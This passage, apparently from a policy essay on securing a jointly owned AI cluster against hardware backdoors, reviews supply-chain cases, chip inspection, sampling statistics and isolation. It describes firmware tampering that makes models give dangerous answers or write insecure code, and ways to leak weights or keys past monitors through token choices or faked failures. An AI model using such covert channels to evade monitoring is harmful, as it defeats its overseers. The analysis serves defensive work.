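Nvidia helped with the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson said that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access blocked this route. Eclypsium said that those protections work only if the owners configure them properly, and that the problem was not unique to Nvidia. CNN first reported the findings in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), and two independent experts who reviewed them for CNN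 considered them credible.

Both positions can be true. Nvidia is probably right that a well-configured server would have stopped this attack. But a supplier could start with access that an outside hacker would have to gain. The firm that signs the network card's firmware could put malicious code in it before delivery, and the owners would have to rely on the server's other protections to contain it. In many servers, American companies supply those protections too.

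The attack could affect software as well as a chatbot's advice. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quoted Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could bias a model towards writing insecure code. If the members of a joint cluster used its models to write code for banks or ministries, a backdoor in the cluster could create weaknesses in those systems too. Even if the owners replaced every accelerator, they might still have to find the insecure code already written.

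### What carries over to a cluster

The supplier of a joint cluster would normally deliver general-purpose accelerators before the owners had trained the models they would run, and the owners would then change those models often. A circuit fixed in silicon a year or two earlier could hardly detect a particular reaction inside a model that did not exist when the circuit was made. This is a serious obstacle to reproducing the small-device experiments on a joint cluster.

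*HAMLOCK* excludes data-centre GPUs only because they use too much power for the small devices it covers, so their exclusion is not evidence that they are safe. The supplying country might also influence the model. If the project hired an American company to develop its AI and ran the result on American accelerators, the two companies could make the necessary changes to both the model and the chips, but only if they conspired or each had a spy on the staff. Owners who built on a published model from a company in the supplying country would face a weaker form of the same risk.

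An attack on a particular model is more plausible in firmware or drivers than in the circuits. The designer can update firmware and drivers after it learns which models the owners use, and the driver handles the model every time the model runs. The owners could make such an attack harder by refusing updates or not telling the designer about their models.

Cruder backdoors need no knowledge of the model. Whatever the chip is calculating, they can make it stop on a certain date, occasionally multiply incorrectly or copy an encryption key. A Taiwanese foundry has the chip's layout but neither the model nor the signing key, so it would probably be limited to backdoors like these. They are therefore the more realistic danger for the cluster's owners, although the experiments have mostly tested more sophisticated ones.

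### Getting secrets out

A backdoor that stops a chip can work entirely inside the data centre, but one that steals secrets must also get them to someone outside. The accelerator usually has no direct connection to the internet, so the stolen data would have to pass through a network card, a management processor or some other part of the server. Owners who monitored the traffic might see the data leave.

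The saboteur could hide a small amount of data in traffic that the owners expected, such as maintenance reports. Whether this would be enough depends on what the saboteur wants to send. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits. Sending it through a hidden channel at 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years, while sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

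A thief would therefore do better to steal the key and obtain the encrypted model some other way, for example by copying it from a cable between two sites. Without the key, such a copy would normally be worthless. The members of a cluster spread across several countries would send one another a lot of encrypted data, and a leaked key could expose all the data it protected.

If the owners disconnected the cluster completely, the saboteur would need another way to get data out. A failed accelerator might carry a stolen key in hidden memory when the owners sent it back to the designer for repair. The owners could prevent that by destroying failed chips instead of returning them, but they would then lose the repair service.

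### A bug or a backdoor?

Some accidental flaws would be effective backdoors. Researchers at the University of Toronto found that changing a single bit in a GPU's memory could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% (Osborne, 2026, *AI's hidden attack surface*). They used a weakness called Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells until the electrical disturbance changes a bit in a neighbouring row. The weakness is an accidental result of memory makers packing the cells so closely together.

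In 2026, two other teams used the same weakness in two older Nvidia cards to take over the whole computer. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, noted that the attack works only when a memory protection is off, which is the default. This weakens Nvidia's argument that protections on memory access make such attacks harmless, at least for owners who keep the default settings. But the cards use a different kind of memory from the high-bandwidth memory in large AI accelerators, so the result may not apply to a cluster.

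NVIDIA's security researchers found an equally suspicious function in the firmware of a server's management processor. It was undocumented and let anyone with the right login read and change part of the processor's memory. Someone may have written it to help with testing and forgotten to remove it. But a spy could have written much the same code, hoping people would mistake it for a leftover testing tool.

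Specialists can disagree about whether a function is a backdoor even after studying it closely. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods announced that they had found a backdoor in a chip sold for military use. The manufacturer, Microsemi, said that the function was for internal testing and was not designed to bypass the customer's security. *HAMLOCK* counts a backdoor in chips of this kind as documented. The researchers showed what the circuit could do, but this could not establish why the company put it there.

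To tell a bug from a backdoor, the owners would need evidence about the people who made the flaw, such as internal emails or an engineer willing to talk. They could rarely get this from the chip. A supplier could also exploit an accidental flaw, keeping quiet about it and delaying the repair. If someone else later found the flaw, the supplier could truthfully say that nobody had planted it.

If a treaty among the owners punished only deliberate backdoors, the supplier could claim that nearly every flaw discovered was an accident. It would be much easier to apply a rule that required the supplier to repair or replace any chip with a serious flaw by a fixed date, whatever the cause of the flaw.

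### Crypto AG

The most successful known backdoor was in machines that governments bought to keep secrets. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption equipment to more than 120 countries. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The agencies had its machines use weakened encryption so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages.

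The machines turned messages into what looked like nonsense, and the recipients' machines correctly recovered them. The weakness was in the mathematics of the encryption, so an ordinary test of whether a machine worked would never have found it. The machines did not need to send secrets to the CIA, because customers transmitted the encrypted messages themselves and the agencies could intercept them.

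The two agencies owned the company together but disagreed about whom to spy on. The targets included allies, and according to the CIA's internal history, the Germans were taken aback by how willing the Americans were to spy on friendly countries, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all NATO members at some point during the operation.

The secret lasted almost 50 years. In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the operation, and held him for nine months. He came home suspicious and spoke to the press. The BND decided the risk of exposure was too great and sold its share to the CIA in 1993. In 1995, the Baltimore Sun published evidence that the American National Security Agency (NSA) had rigged the machines. Several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran soon started buying again. The CIA kept the company until 2018. In February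 2020, the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed who had owned it, using the agencies' own histories.

Some customers had suspected the machines, and a few of the company's own engineers had noticed that the encryption was oddly weak, but the full story came from leaked documents. Exposure also hurt sales less than one might expect, since some governments kept buying equipment they had good reason to distrust. The owners of a cluster might likewise keep buying accelerators they suspected if they could not get others as good.

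### Opening the boxes

The NSA has also added backdoors after products left the factory. An internal document from June 2010 described how its staff diverted shipments of servers and routers on their way to customers abroad, opened the boxes and installed devices that would later contact the agency. They then repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph in the document showed them opening a box from the American company Cisco.

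This programme became public because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave the agency's files to journalists, not because customers exposed it. Der Spiegel reported the interceptions in December 2013, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the document and the photograph in May 2014. The method had therefore stayed secret for at least three and a half years.

Cisco said it had not helped, and its chief executive complained to President Obama that such operations would undermine confidence in American technology. The company later offered to ship equipment for sensitive customers to addresses that did not identify them. The case weakens one of the buyers' main reassurances, that Nvidia would never risk its reputation by hiding a backdoor, because the US government might be able to add one without telling Nvidia.

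A joint cluster would be easy to target in this way, because its orders would be huge and their destination would be well known. But the agency would have to open many boxes to control most of the machines. It could more easily alter a few network devices, which might be enough for spying but probably not for shutting down the whole cluster.

### Trains that refused to start

The Polish manufacturer Newag built electric trains for several regional railways. In 2021, an independent workshop, SPS, won a contract to overhaul some of them for the railway in Lower Silesia. After the overhaul, the trains would not start. SPS had followed the manual and could find no fault, and the railway began to lose patience with the workshop.

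In spring 2022, SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of ethical hackers. By the end of August they had found the cause and got the trains running again. The trains' software stopped them from moving under certain conditions. One was that satellite positioning showed a train had spent at least ten days at the workshops of certain Newag competitors. Another involved a date. The hackers also found a sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that removed a lock.

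They published their findings in December 2023. Newag denied that it had added the locks, suggested that someone else had tampered with the software, and sued SPS and the hackers. The evidence that the locks existed is strong, because the researchers read the code and used what they learned to restart trains, but Newag still disputes who put the code there.

The locks needed no remote command, so disconnecting the trains from a network would not have stopped them. The penalty for using another repairer was also a hidden way to enforce dependence on the manufacturer. An accelerator could similarly be built to slow down after someone other than its designer repaired it, and the owners would probably blame the repair.

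The concealment lasted a much shorter time than at Crypto AG. The locks drew attention because they stopped trains, and a company that was losing money had a strong reason to pay for an investigation. The investigators could also copy and read the software, whereas hidden circuits would have been much harder to examine.

### The disputed Supermicro report

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If true, this would be the best example of a backdoor added during board assembly.

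Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting. In 2021 it published a second article, in which former officials and others described investigations into Supermicro.

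Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. Because so many machines went to so many owners, this is strong evidence against the story, though it does not rule out a smaller operation. The report is therefore poor evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack. It does show how hard it would be for a cluster's owners to settle an accusation among themselves if the evidence were secret.

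### China questions Nvidia

China made a similar accusation against Nvidia in 2025. The H20 was a weaker accelerator that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export rules. In July, the US government agreed to let the company resume selling it. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted to require tracking in exported accelerators, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

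Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a longer published reply that companies should never build kill switches into chips because hackers and hostile governments would find ways to use them. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August the press reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause work on it.

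China has not published any technical evidence of a backdoor. It also had another reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy accelerators from domestic designers such as Huawei. But its concern had some basis, since American politicians were openly discussing controls on exported chips, and Nvidia could not prove that a chip with billions of transistors contained nothing hidden.

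In January 2026, the United States began considering sales of a more powerful accelerator, the H200, to China case by case, which made the H20 less important. The dispute about hidden functions remained unresolved. Meanwhile, Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool would be compulsory for non-US cloud companies, openly introducing part of what China had feared. The tool is not evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but it makes it harder to rely on a promise that Nvidia's products will not track their owners.

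### Would the supplier take the risk?

A supplier considering a backdoor has to weigh what it would gain against what exposure would cost. Let *V* be the value of the backdoor, *L* the loss if someone exposed it, and *q* the chance of exposure in any one year. Over *T* years, the backdoor is worth having only if:

V > L × (1 − (1 − q)^T)

If the chance of exposure were 2% a year, it would be about 18% over ten years. The backdoor would then have to be worth at least 18% of what the supplier would lose if exposed. A backdoor that leaks secrets might meet this test, because the supplier can use it repeatedly without drawing attention. If the supplier used one to stop a whole cluster, the owners would investigate at once and exposure would be close to certain, so the gain from that single use would have to exceed the entire loss.

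On commercial grounds alone, hiding a backdoor would be a very bad decision for a company such as Nvidia. If the backdoor were exposed, the loss could be enormous, because Nvidia would lose customers and governments that had hesitated to fund a rival would have a reason to do so. Nvidia would also gain little from a backdoor, because it can already put pressure on a customer by refusing chips and repairs.

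A government would weigh a backdoor differently, because it would receive most of the benefit while the company bore much of the harm. The CIA removed this conflict at Crypto AG by buying the company, which was small and worth little compared with the intelligence it produced. The NSA avoided it by opening shipments itself. Nvidia is far too large and closely watched to be bought secretly, but an agency could still recruit an engineer, steal a signing key or intercept shipments.

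A government that only wanted a concession from its co-owners would do better to delay an export licence, which it can do openly and reverse later. It would have more reason to use a backdoor if it wanted secrets, or in an emergency when it no longer cared about future sales. During an "intelligence explosion", for example, American leaders might think that losing Nvidia's foreign customers mattered little.

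The other members would have to allow for that possibility even if no backdoor existed. In a crisis, they might give in to a supplier that had never hidden anything, for fear that their machines would stop.

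## Can the owners check that their chips are clean?

Ordinary tests would probably miss a dormant backdoor, so owners who wanted to check for one would have to examine the chip's circuits. They would need to find out whether the factory followed the design and whether the design itself contained a backdoor.

If every chip matches its design, the owners can stop worrying about secret changes made by the foundry, or by a spy who altered the design files on their way there. They would still have to worry about the designer, because a chip that matches a design with a backdoor has the backdoor too. Comparing chips with their designs would therefore protect the other members of a joint cluster much better from Taiwan than from the United States.

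### Comparing a chip with its layout

A chip is a stack of layers, with the transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. Inspecting a chip destroys it, because the laboratory removes the packaging with acid or a milling machine and then strips away material to reach the layer it wants to see. An electron microscope photographs that layer in thousands of small, overlapping pictures. Software joins the pictures and compares them with the layout, the file that specifies where the foundry should put every shape.

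*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips, each from a different manufacturing generation. The team could not secretly alter finished chips, so Moos, who had designed them, altered the layout files instead. He made ten changes to each file, so that each chip appeared to contain six swapped cells and four extra ones (a cell is a ready-made block of transistors that performs one simple logical operation). His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

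The team found 37 of the 40 changes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced of the four, where a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The team found all the extra cells, which are easier to spot because they sit where the layout shows only filler.

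Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures with a better way of comparing cells. Their method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three the first team had missed. The table compares the two results for swapped cells.

| Chip generation | Area photographed | Microscope time | Swaps found, 2023 | Swaps found, 2026 | False alarms, 2023 | False alarms, 2026 |
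|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because Moos chose his changes at random and a saboteur would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues found that every generation had some cells that do different things but look identical, or nearly so, in the pictures. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help much. To show that this mattered, the team designed a small processor, never manufactured, in which swapping a few such cells disabled the security checks.

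Their remedy is for designers to avoid the look-alike cells. A saboteur could still use them, but could not swap one into the design unnoticed. On the 28-nanometre chip, this increased the circuit's size, delay and power use by less than 0.05% each. But the designer has to make this change before the chip goes to the factory, so a cluster's owners could only ask Nvidia to adopt it for future accelerators.

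A designer can also lay out a chip so that the foundry has less room to add a backdoor. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three experts who tried to insert backdoors. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses.

Both studies of the Bochum chips considered only swapped or added cells. A foundry with full control of production could also change the silicon's chemistry without changing any shapes. More sensitive microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expected it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. They recommended starting with cheaper precautions, such as protecting the layout file against tampering, restricting who can open it and recording every change.

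### From test chips to accelerators

The Bochum chips were much smaller than an accelerator and made with older technology. The photographed part of the 28-nanometre chip covered less than one square millimetre. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon of around 800 square millimetres each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). It belongs to the 3-nanometre generation.

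Photographing one layer of a Rubin GPU would take nearly seven years at the speed of the Bochum microscope, or about 25 days with 100 such microscopes. Smaller features also need finer pictures, and halving the pixel width would quadruple the number of pixels. If the 2026 method produced false alarms at the same rate per square millimetre as on the 28-nanometre chip, an analyst would have about 150,000 to check. The actual number would probably be higher, because Dorschel and colleagues expected cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink.

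Published research lags behind chip manufacturing. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from chips and other devices. Most of the work on manufactured chips dealt with the 180 to 28 nanometre generations, introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers covered the transistor type introduced in about 2012, and none covered the newest type, which arrived in about 2022. Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reproduce the main results of the 30 papers that had published tools or data, and succeeded with seven.

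Government laboratories may be well ahead of this. The work requires equipment costing millions of dollars and rare skills found mostly in national security and supply-chain work. Outsiders can't tell how good those laboratories are, though, and a small member such as New Zealand would probably have to rely on a partner's findings. If that partner were the United States, New Zealand would be asking the chips' supplier whether they were clean. Germany might be a better choice, since its Federal Criminal Police Office worked with the Bochum team.

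Inspectors could save time by examining only the most important circuits, such as those that store secret keys and check firmware. If these took up 1% of the chip, one microscope could photograph a layer of them in 25 days. This would help against a backdoor that steals keys, but the inspectors would miss a hidden timer elsewhere on the chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests ways to divide the work. A laboratory could strip several copies of a chip to different depths and photograph all the layers at once. It could also use microscopes with many electron beams. Some machines that draw patterns for chipmaking already have 260,000 beams. These methods would make inspection faster but would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

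### How many chips to destroy

A foundry prints its chips from masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. If a saboteur changes masks that every chip shares, every chip has the backdoor, and a good scan of any one chip can reveal it. A careful laboratory would still set aside several, because a mistake while stripping a chip's layers for the scan can ruin it.

If the owners scan only some of their chips, they might find those clean and wrongly clear the rest. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a foundry could make a second set of masks and use it for only part of a batch. An agency that intercepted shipments could also replace a few accelerators with altered ones.

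Suppose a share *p* of the chips contains the backdoor, and the owners pick *n* chips at random from a large delivery. The chance that they pick at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips contain the backdoor, the owners must destroy 299 for a 95% chance of including one that has it. If only 10 chips in a cluster of 100,000 contain it, they must destroy about 26,000, more than a quarter of the cluster. The formula gives nearly 30,000 in that case, but the true number is lower because each clean chip they destroy raises the share of altered chips among those left. The table also gives the value of the destroyed chips at $25,000 each, Epoch AI's figure for an H100.

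| Altered chips in a cluster of 100,000 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of including one | Value of destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | 29 | $0.7 million |
| 1,000 | 299 | $7.5 million |
| 100 | About 2,950 | $74 million |
| 10 | About 26,000 | $650 million |

A saboteur who wanted to shut down much of the cluster would have to alter thousands of chips, so the owners would need to destroy and inspect a random sample of only a few dozen to have a good chance of finding one. A spy who wanted to steal an encryption key might need only a few altered chips in the right machines. Sampling is therefore a much better defence against a shutdown than against spying.

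The owners also have to recognise an altered chip when they have one under the microscope. If the inspection had only a 50% chance of spotting the change, they would need to inspect 598 chips instead of 299 in the 1% case. This assumes that misses are random, but inspection would miss a look-alike cell every time, however many chips the owners destroyed.

The owners should choose the sample themselves, after delivery, so that nobody can steer them towards clean chips. They could also examine accelerators that have broken down. At a failure rate of 9% a year, up to 9,000 accelerators in a cluster of 100,000 would fail annually. If 10 altered chips were as likely to fail as the others, there would be a 61% chance of at least one failing within a year. However, the owners would have to give up the supplier's repair service for the chips they examined, and a careful saboteur might make the altered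 ones unusually reliable.

Microscope time is a bigger obstacle than the price of the chips. At the Bochum speed, photographing one layer of each of 299 Rubin GPUs would take one microscope about 2,000 years. For now, a joint project could realistically examine a few accelerators thoroughly, or the security circuits of a few hundred.

Even limited inspection could deter a supplier. If inspections raised the annual chance of exposure from 2% to 20%, the ten-year chance would rise from about 18% to 89%. But a supplier that knew how the inspections worked would choose a backdoor the inspectors could not find, so the deterrent would be much weaker.

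### Inspection that leaves the chip working

If inspectors could see inside a chip without destroying it, the owners could check every accelerator and still use it. X-rays offer one way to do this. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* reports imaging circuits at resolutions finer than 20 nanometres at a synchrotron, a large research machine that produces very intense X-rays.

The difficulty is again speed. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* reports a synchrotron scan of a 25-by-93-micrometre piece of a 16-nanometre chip. The piece's longer side is about the width of a human hair. The scan took 12.5 hours, and computers needed another 362 hours for the first stage of turning the data into pictures. At that rate, scanning a Rubin GPU would take nearly a thousand years. The scan served as a benchmark for a method designed to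 need much less data, so the scanning time should fall.

Ordinary laboratories have weaker X-ray sources but are improving quickly. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a three-dimensional scan of a region equal in volume to a cube 11 micrometres wide. A new detector cut the scanning time from about 240 hours to just over 10. But the chip was from the 130-nanometre generation, and its smallest features in the scan were 160 nanometres wide.

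Ashok and colleagues instead mapped the magnetic fields that electric currents create in a working chip. They placed a thin diamond on the chip, lit it with a laser, and used the glow from defects in the diamond to measure the field at hundreds of thousands of points within a few minutes. Software then sorted the maps into groups, without a chip known to be clean to compare them with. It could detect a backdoor whose trigger took up as little as 0.5% of the chip's logic.

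On a Rubin GPU, 0.5% of the transistors would be about 1.7 billion, and a backdoor could be far smaller. The circuits in *HAMLOCK* took up about 0.1% or less of a much simpler chip. Ashok and colleagues also worked with reprogrammable chips and removed the packaging first. Magnetic maps might reveal a crude change to some of the accelerators in a batch, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the chips have no backdoor.

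### When the owners suspect the designer

All these comparisons look for differences from the layout or from other chips. If the owners suspect the designer, they cannot trust the layout as a reference, and every chip may contain the same backdoor. They would have to study the design and decide whether each part has a legitimate purpose. Baker and colleagues noted that hardware security research often assumes a dishonest manufacturer but an honest designer.

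A designer has much more freedom than a foundry. A foundry must fit its change into a finished layout without disturbing nearby circuits, so it can usually add only a little. A designer can spread a backdoor across the chip, test it for months and describe it in the manual as a maintenance function. It could also approve its own malicious firmware, or give false figures for the chip's speed, which would mislead anyone who used them to calculate how much computing the cluster had done.

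To check a chip's design, the owners would first need to see it. Engineers write the design as code, which software turns into a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections) and then into a layout. The owners would want all three, and a way to confirm that each follows from the one before. Otherwise Nvidia could show them code with no backdoor and manufacture a different design.

The owners could try to repeat the translation from code to chip layout, but modern design software may use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores to process a single chip's design, and it does not always produce the same result twice. They could instead check directly whether a scanned chip matches the code, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. The owners would also have to trust the design software, and two of the three firms that dominate that market are American.

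Nvidia would probably resist disclosing its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggested it might lose less than it feared, because thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading chip designs already and because disclosure would increase customers' confidence. Neither argument is likely to persuade a company that dominates its market and can sell its chips without disclosing anything.

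A more modest request would be to open only the security components, which store the keys and check the firmware. Designers have already published open versions of such components. But Baker and colleagues warned that an open component could be a decoy. Nvidia could include it exactly as published while a hidden circuit actually stored the keys and checked the firmware. Inspectors would therefore also have to trace the open component's connections to the rest of the chip.

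Firmware, like the software on Newag's trains, is easier to examine than circuits. If Nvidia shared the source code, the owners could build the firmware themselves and check that its fingerprint matched that of the firmware on their chips. The small start-up program built into the silicon is the hardest part to check. It helps measure the firmware, so a malicious version could go undetected. Baker and colleagues suggested using a microscope to read the memory that holds this program.

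Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, called computing infrastructure that both sides can trust "a tall order". They thought most technical verification methods needed years of research. But they were writing mainly about rivals such as the United States and China, and allied owners might accept less certainty. They also argued that physical access can often substitute for technology, so allied owners could negotiate for inspectors in the foundry or engineers inside the design team.

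### Formal proofs and AI reviewers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design has a certain property in every possible situation, including those that no test would reach. For example, the owners could ask for a proof that a chip's secret number never leaves its security component. The chip could still contain a timer that stops it in 2030. To rule out every unwanted function, the owners would need a complete description of what the chip should do and a proof that it does nothing else.

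Proofs of this kind take a lot of skilled work, so they suit small components better than whole accelerators. Baker and colleagues expected AI to reduce the work required. That is more plausible now than when they wrote, because AI systems have become much better at producing proofs that a computer can check.

AI can also review a design for weaknesses. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on NVDLA, a published Nvidia accelerator design that is much simpler than the company's data-centre GPUs. The AI system examined the module that receives configuration commands and found that it never checked whether the sender had permission. The system then wrote simulation tests, in which the module accepted all 31 commands and forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator. The remaining command went to an unused address.

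Hasan and colleagues did not conclude that NVDLA was insecure, because another part of a finished chip might block unauthorised commands before they reached the module. They also warned that language models can invent faults, so engineers need to confirm the results by simulation or proof. The experiment suggests that AI could help a small team search a design too large for people to read, provided the designer discloses it.

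Other tools search specifically for Trojans. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes a language-model system that locates suspicious parts of the design code. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) covers finding Trojans at a later stage, in the netlist, without a clean chip for comparison. These tools are probably more useful against a rogue engineer or a dishonest subcontractor than against the designer itself, which could run the same tools first and revise its backdoor until they found nothing.

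If the owners found a backdoor in the circuits, they could not repair it with an update. They might be able to block its trigger or stop using the affected part of the chip. Otherwise, they would have to replace the accelerators, possibly with chips from the same company. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion at the H100 price.

### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms control researchers have faced a similar problem since the early 1990s. A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead may have to prove that the object it presents is genuine. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its readings would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Researchers therefore proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail".

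The country hosting a warhead inspection must be sure that the inspection device leaks nothing, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged it to pass a fake. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that it is hard to satisfy both because the host may need to examine the device closely, perhaps without the inspectors present, and this gives the host an excellent opportunity to tamper with it.

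Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted device for such measurements. They attributed this to a lack of trust in the electronics and proposed using very old hardware. Their prototype ran on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor has only about 4,200 transistors. The prototype could detect small differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

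An old processor such as the 6502 has two advantages. It is so simple that little could be hidden in it, and enthusiasts have already mapped every transistor. It was also designed in the 1970s, before anyone had imagined this kind of warhead inspection, so its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat one.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes simplifying the equipment further by using no digital electronics, so neither side has to check any.

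Old processors could not replace accelerators because the cluster needs far more computing power than they provide. A Rubin GPU has about 80 million times as many transistors as a 6502. The argument about timing does partly apply to accelerators, though. Those that governments bought before anyone planned a joint project could not contain a backdoor aimed specifically at that project, but they could contain a general one, and their designer could still sign malicious updates for them.

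Another idea from arms control may be more useful. Some inspection systems compare each warhead with a reference, which inspectors can choose at random from the warheads on a country's own missiles, where the country is unlikely to have put fakes. Similarly, the owners of a cluster could compare their accelerators with others chosen at random from American data centres. They would not need Nvidia's layout to do this, and any differences would suggest that someone had altered the chips meant for foreign partners. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor present in both sets of chips, but the United States would also be exposed to that backdoor.

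The members could also design a small, simple security chip together and inspect it far more thoroughly than they could an accelerator. It could hold their keys or help monitor accelerators that nobody has been able to verify (see the next section).

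## Can a cluster run safely on chips its owners do not trust?

Owners who cannot verify their accelerators can still limit the harm a backdoor would do. They can control what enters and leaves the cluster, measure the chips from outside and repeat some of the work on other hardware. These measures weaken any control embedded in the chips and reduce the information a supplier can collect. They do not protect against denial, because a supplier can still refuse to deliver more chips.

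### Isolation

The simplest measure is an air gap, which means keeping the cluster disconnected from all outside networks. It blocks remote commands, reports to the supplier and most leaks, but it does not stop a hidden timer from going off or an offline licence from expiring.

An isolated cluster can still occupy several sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes an air-gapped network for training and internal use, with encrypted links between buildings. Inner enclaves hold the most valuable models and limit how much data can leave over the network. Staff must carry anything larger on encrypted physical media.

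A saboteur could also get a trigger into an isolated cluster by planting a phrase on a public website and waiting for the owners to unknowingly copy it into their training data. The owners could look for backdoors set to activate on a certain date by setting the date forward a year or two on a few machines, but this test would miss a backdoor that counted the chip's own clock cycles.

Isolation also makes some checks harder. One way to confirm that approved firmware is always running is to query the chips at random moments and require a quick reply. An air gap would block queries from outside, so the owners would have to run their own attestation server inside it and bring in updates on physical media.

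### A guarded gateway

A fully isolated cluster can't serve outside customers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would carry all traffic in and out. They designed it to let an inspector check a data centre whose operator might be cheating, but joint owners could also use it to guard against their own chips.

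The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message, such as connection numbers. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals less. It also sends the inspector a fingerprint of the contents. The inspector can later demand the original data and have a separate facility check that the declared model would have produced it.

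The operator and the inspector do not need to trust the same processor. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

The answers can still carry secrets. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually chooses each one partly at random. A saboteur could manipulate those choices to encode a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) shows how to detect this by rerunning the model's computation and looking for choices that normal variation would not explain.

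Even with such checks, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak. In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and the attacker controls every answer. That would leak about 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's results exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

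A much smaller leak would be enough for an encryption key. The saboteur could fake hardware failures and encode about 13 bits in the point at which each answer breaks off. Twenty faked failures would reveal a 256-bit key, which would take about five hours at the normal failure rate for a cluster of that size, about 96 a day. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) similarly found that some attacks that sent a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 responses, even though its monitor checked for leaks after every response. The owners could reduce the damage by changing their keys often and keeping them off the accelerators where possible.

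The gateway doesn't limit incoming messages, so a customer could send a trigger in an ordinary request. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a later version could reword requests without changing their meaning, although this might make the answers worse. Rewording requests would not help against a trigger in the model's own answer.

Nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Existing network equipment already does similar filtering at that speed, so the main uncertainty is probably whether the whole design would withstand a skilled attack.

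### Taps and sensors inside the cluster

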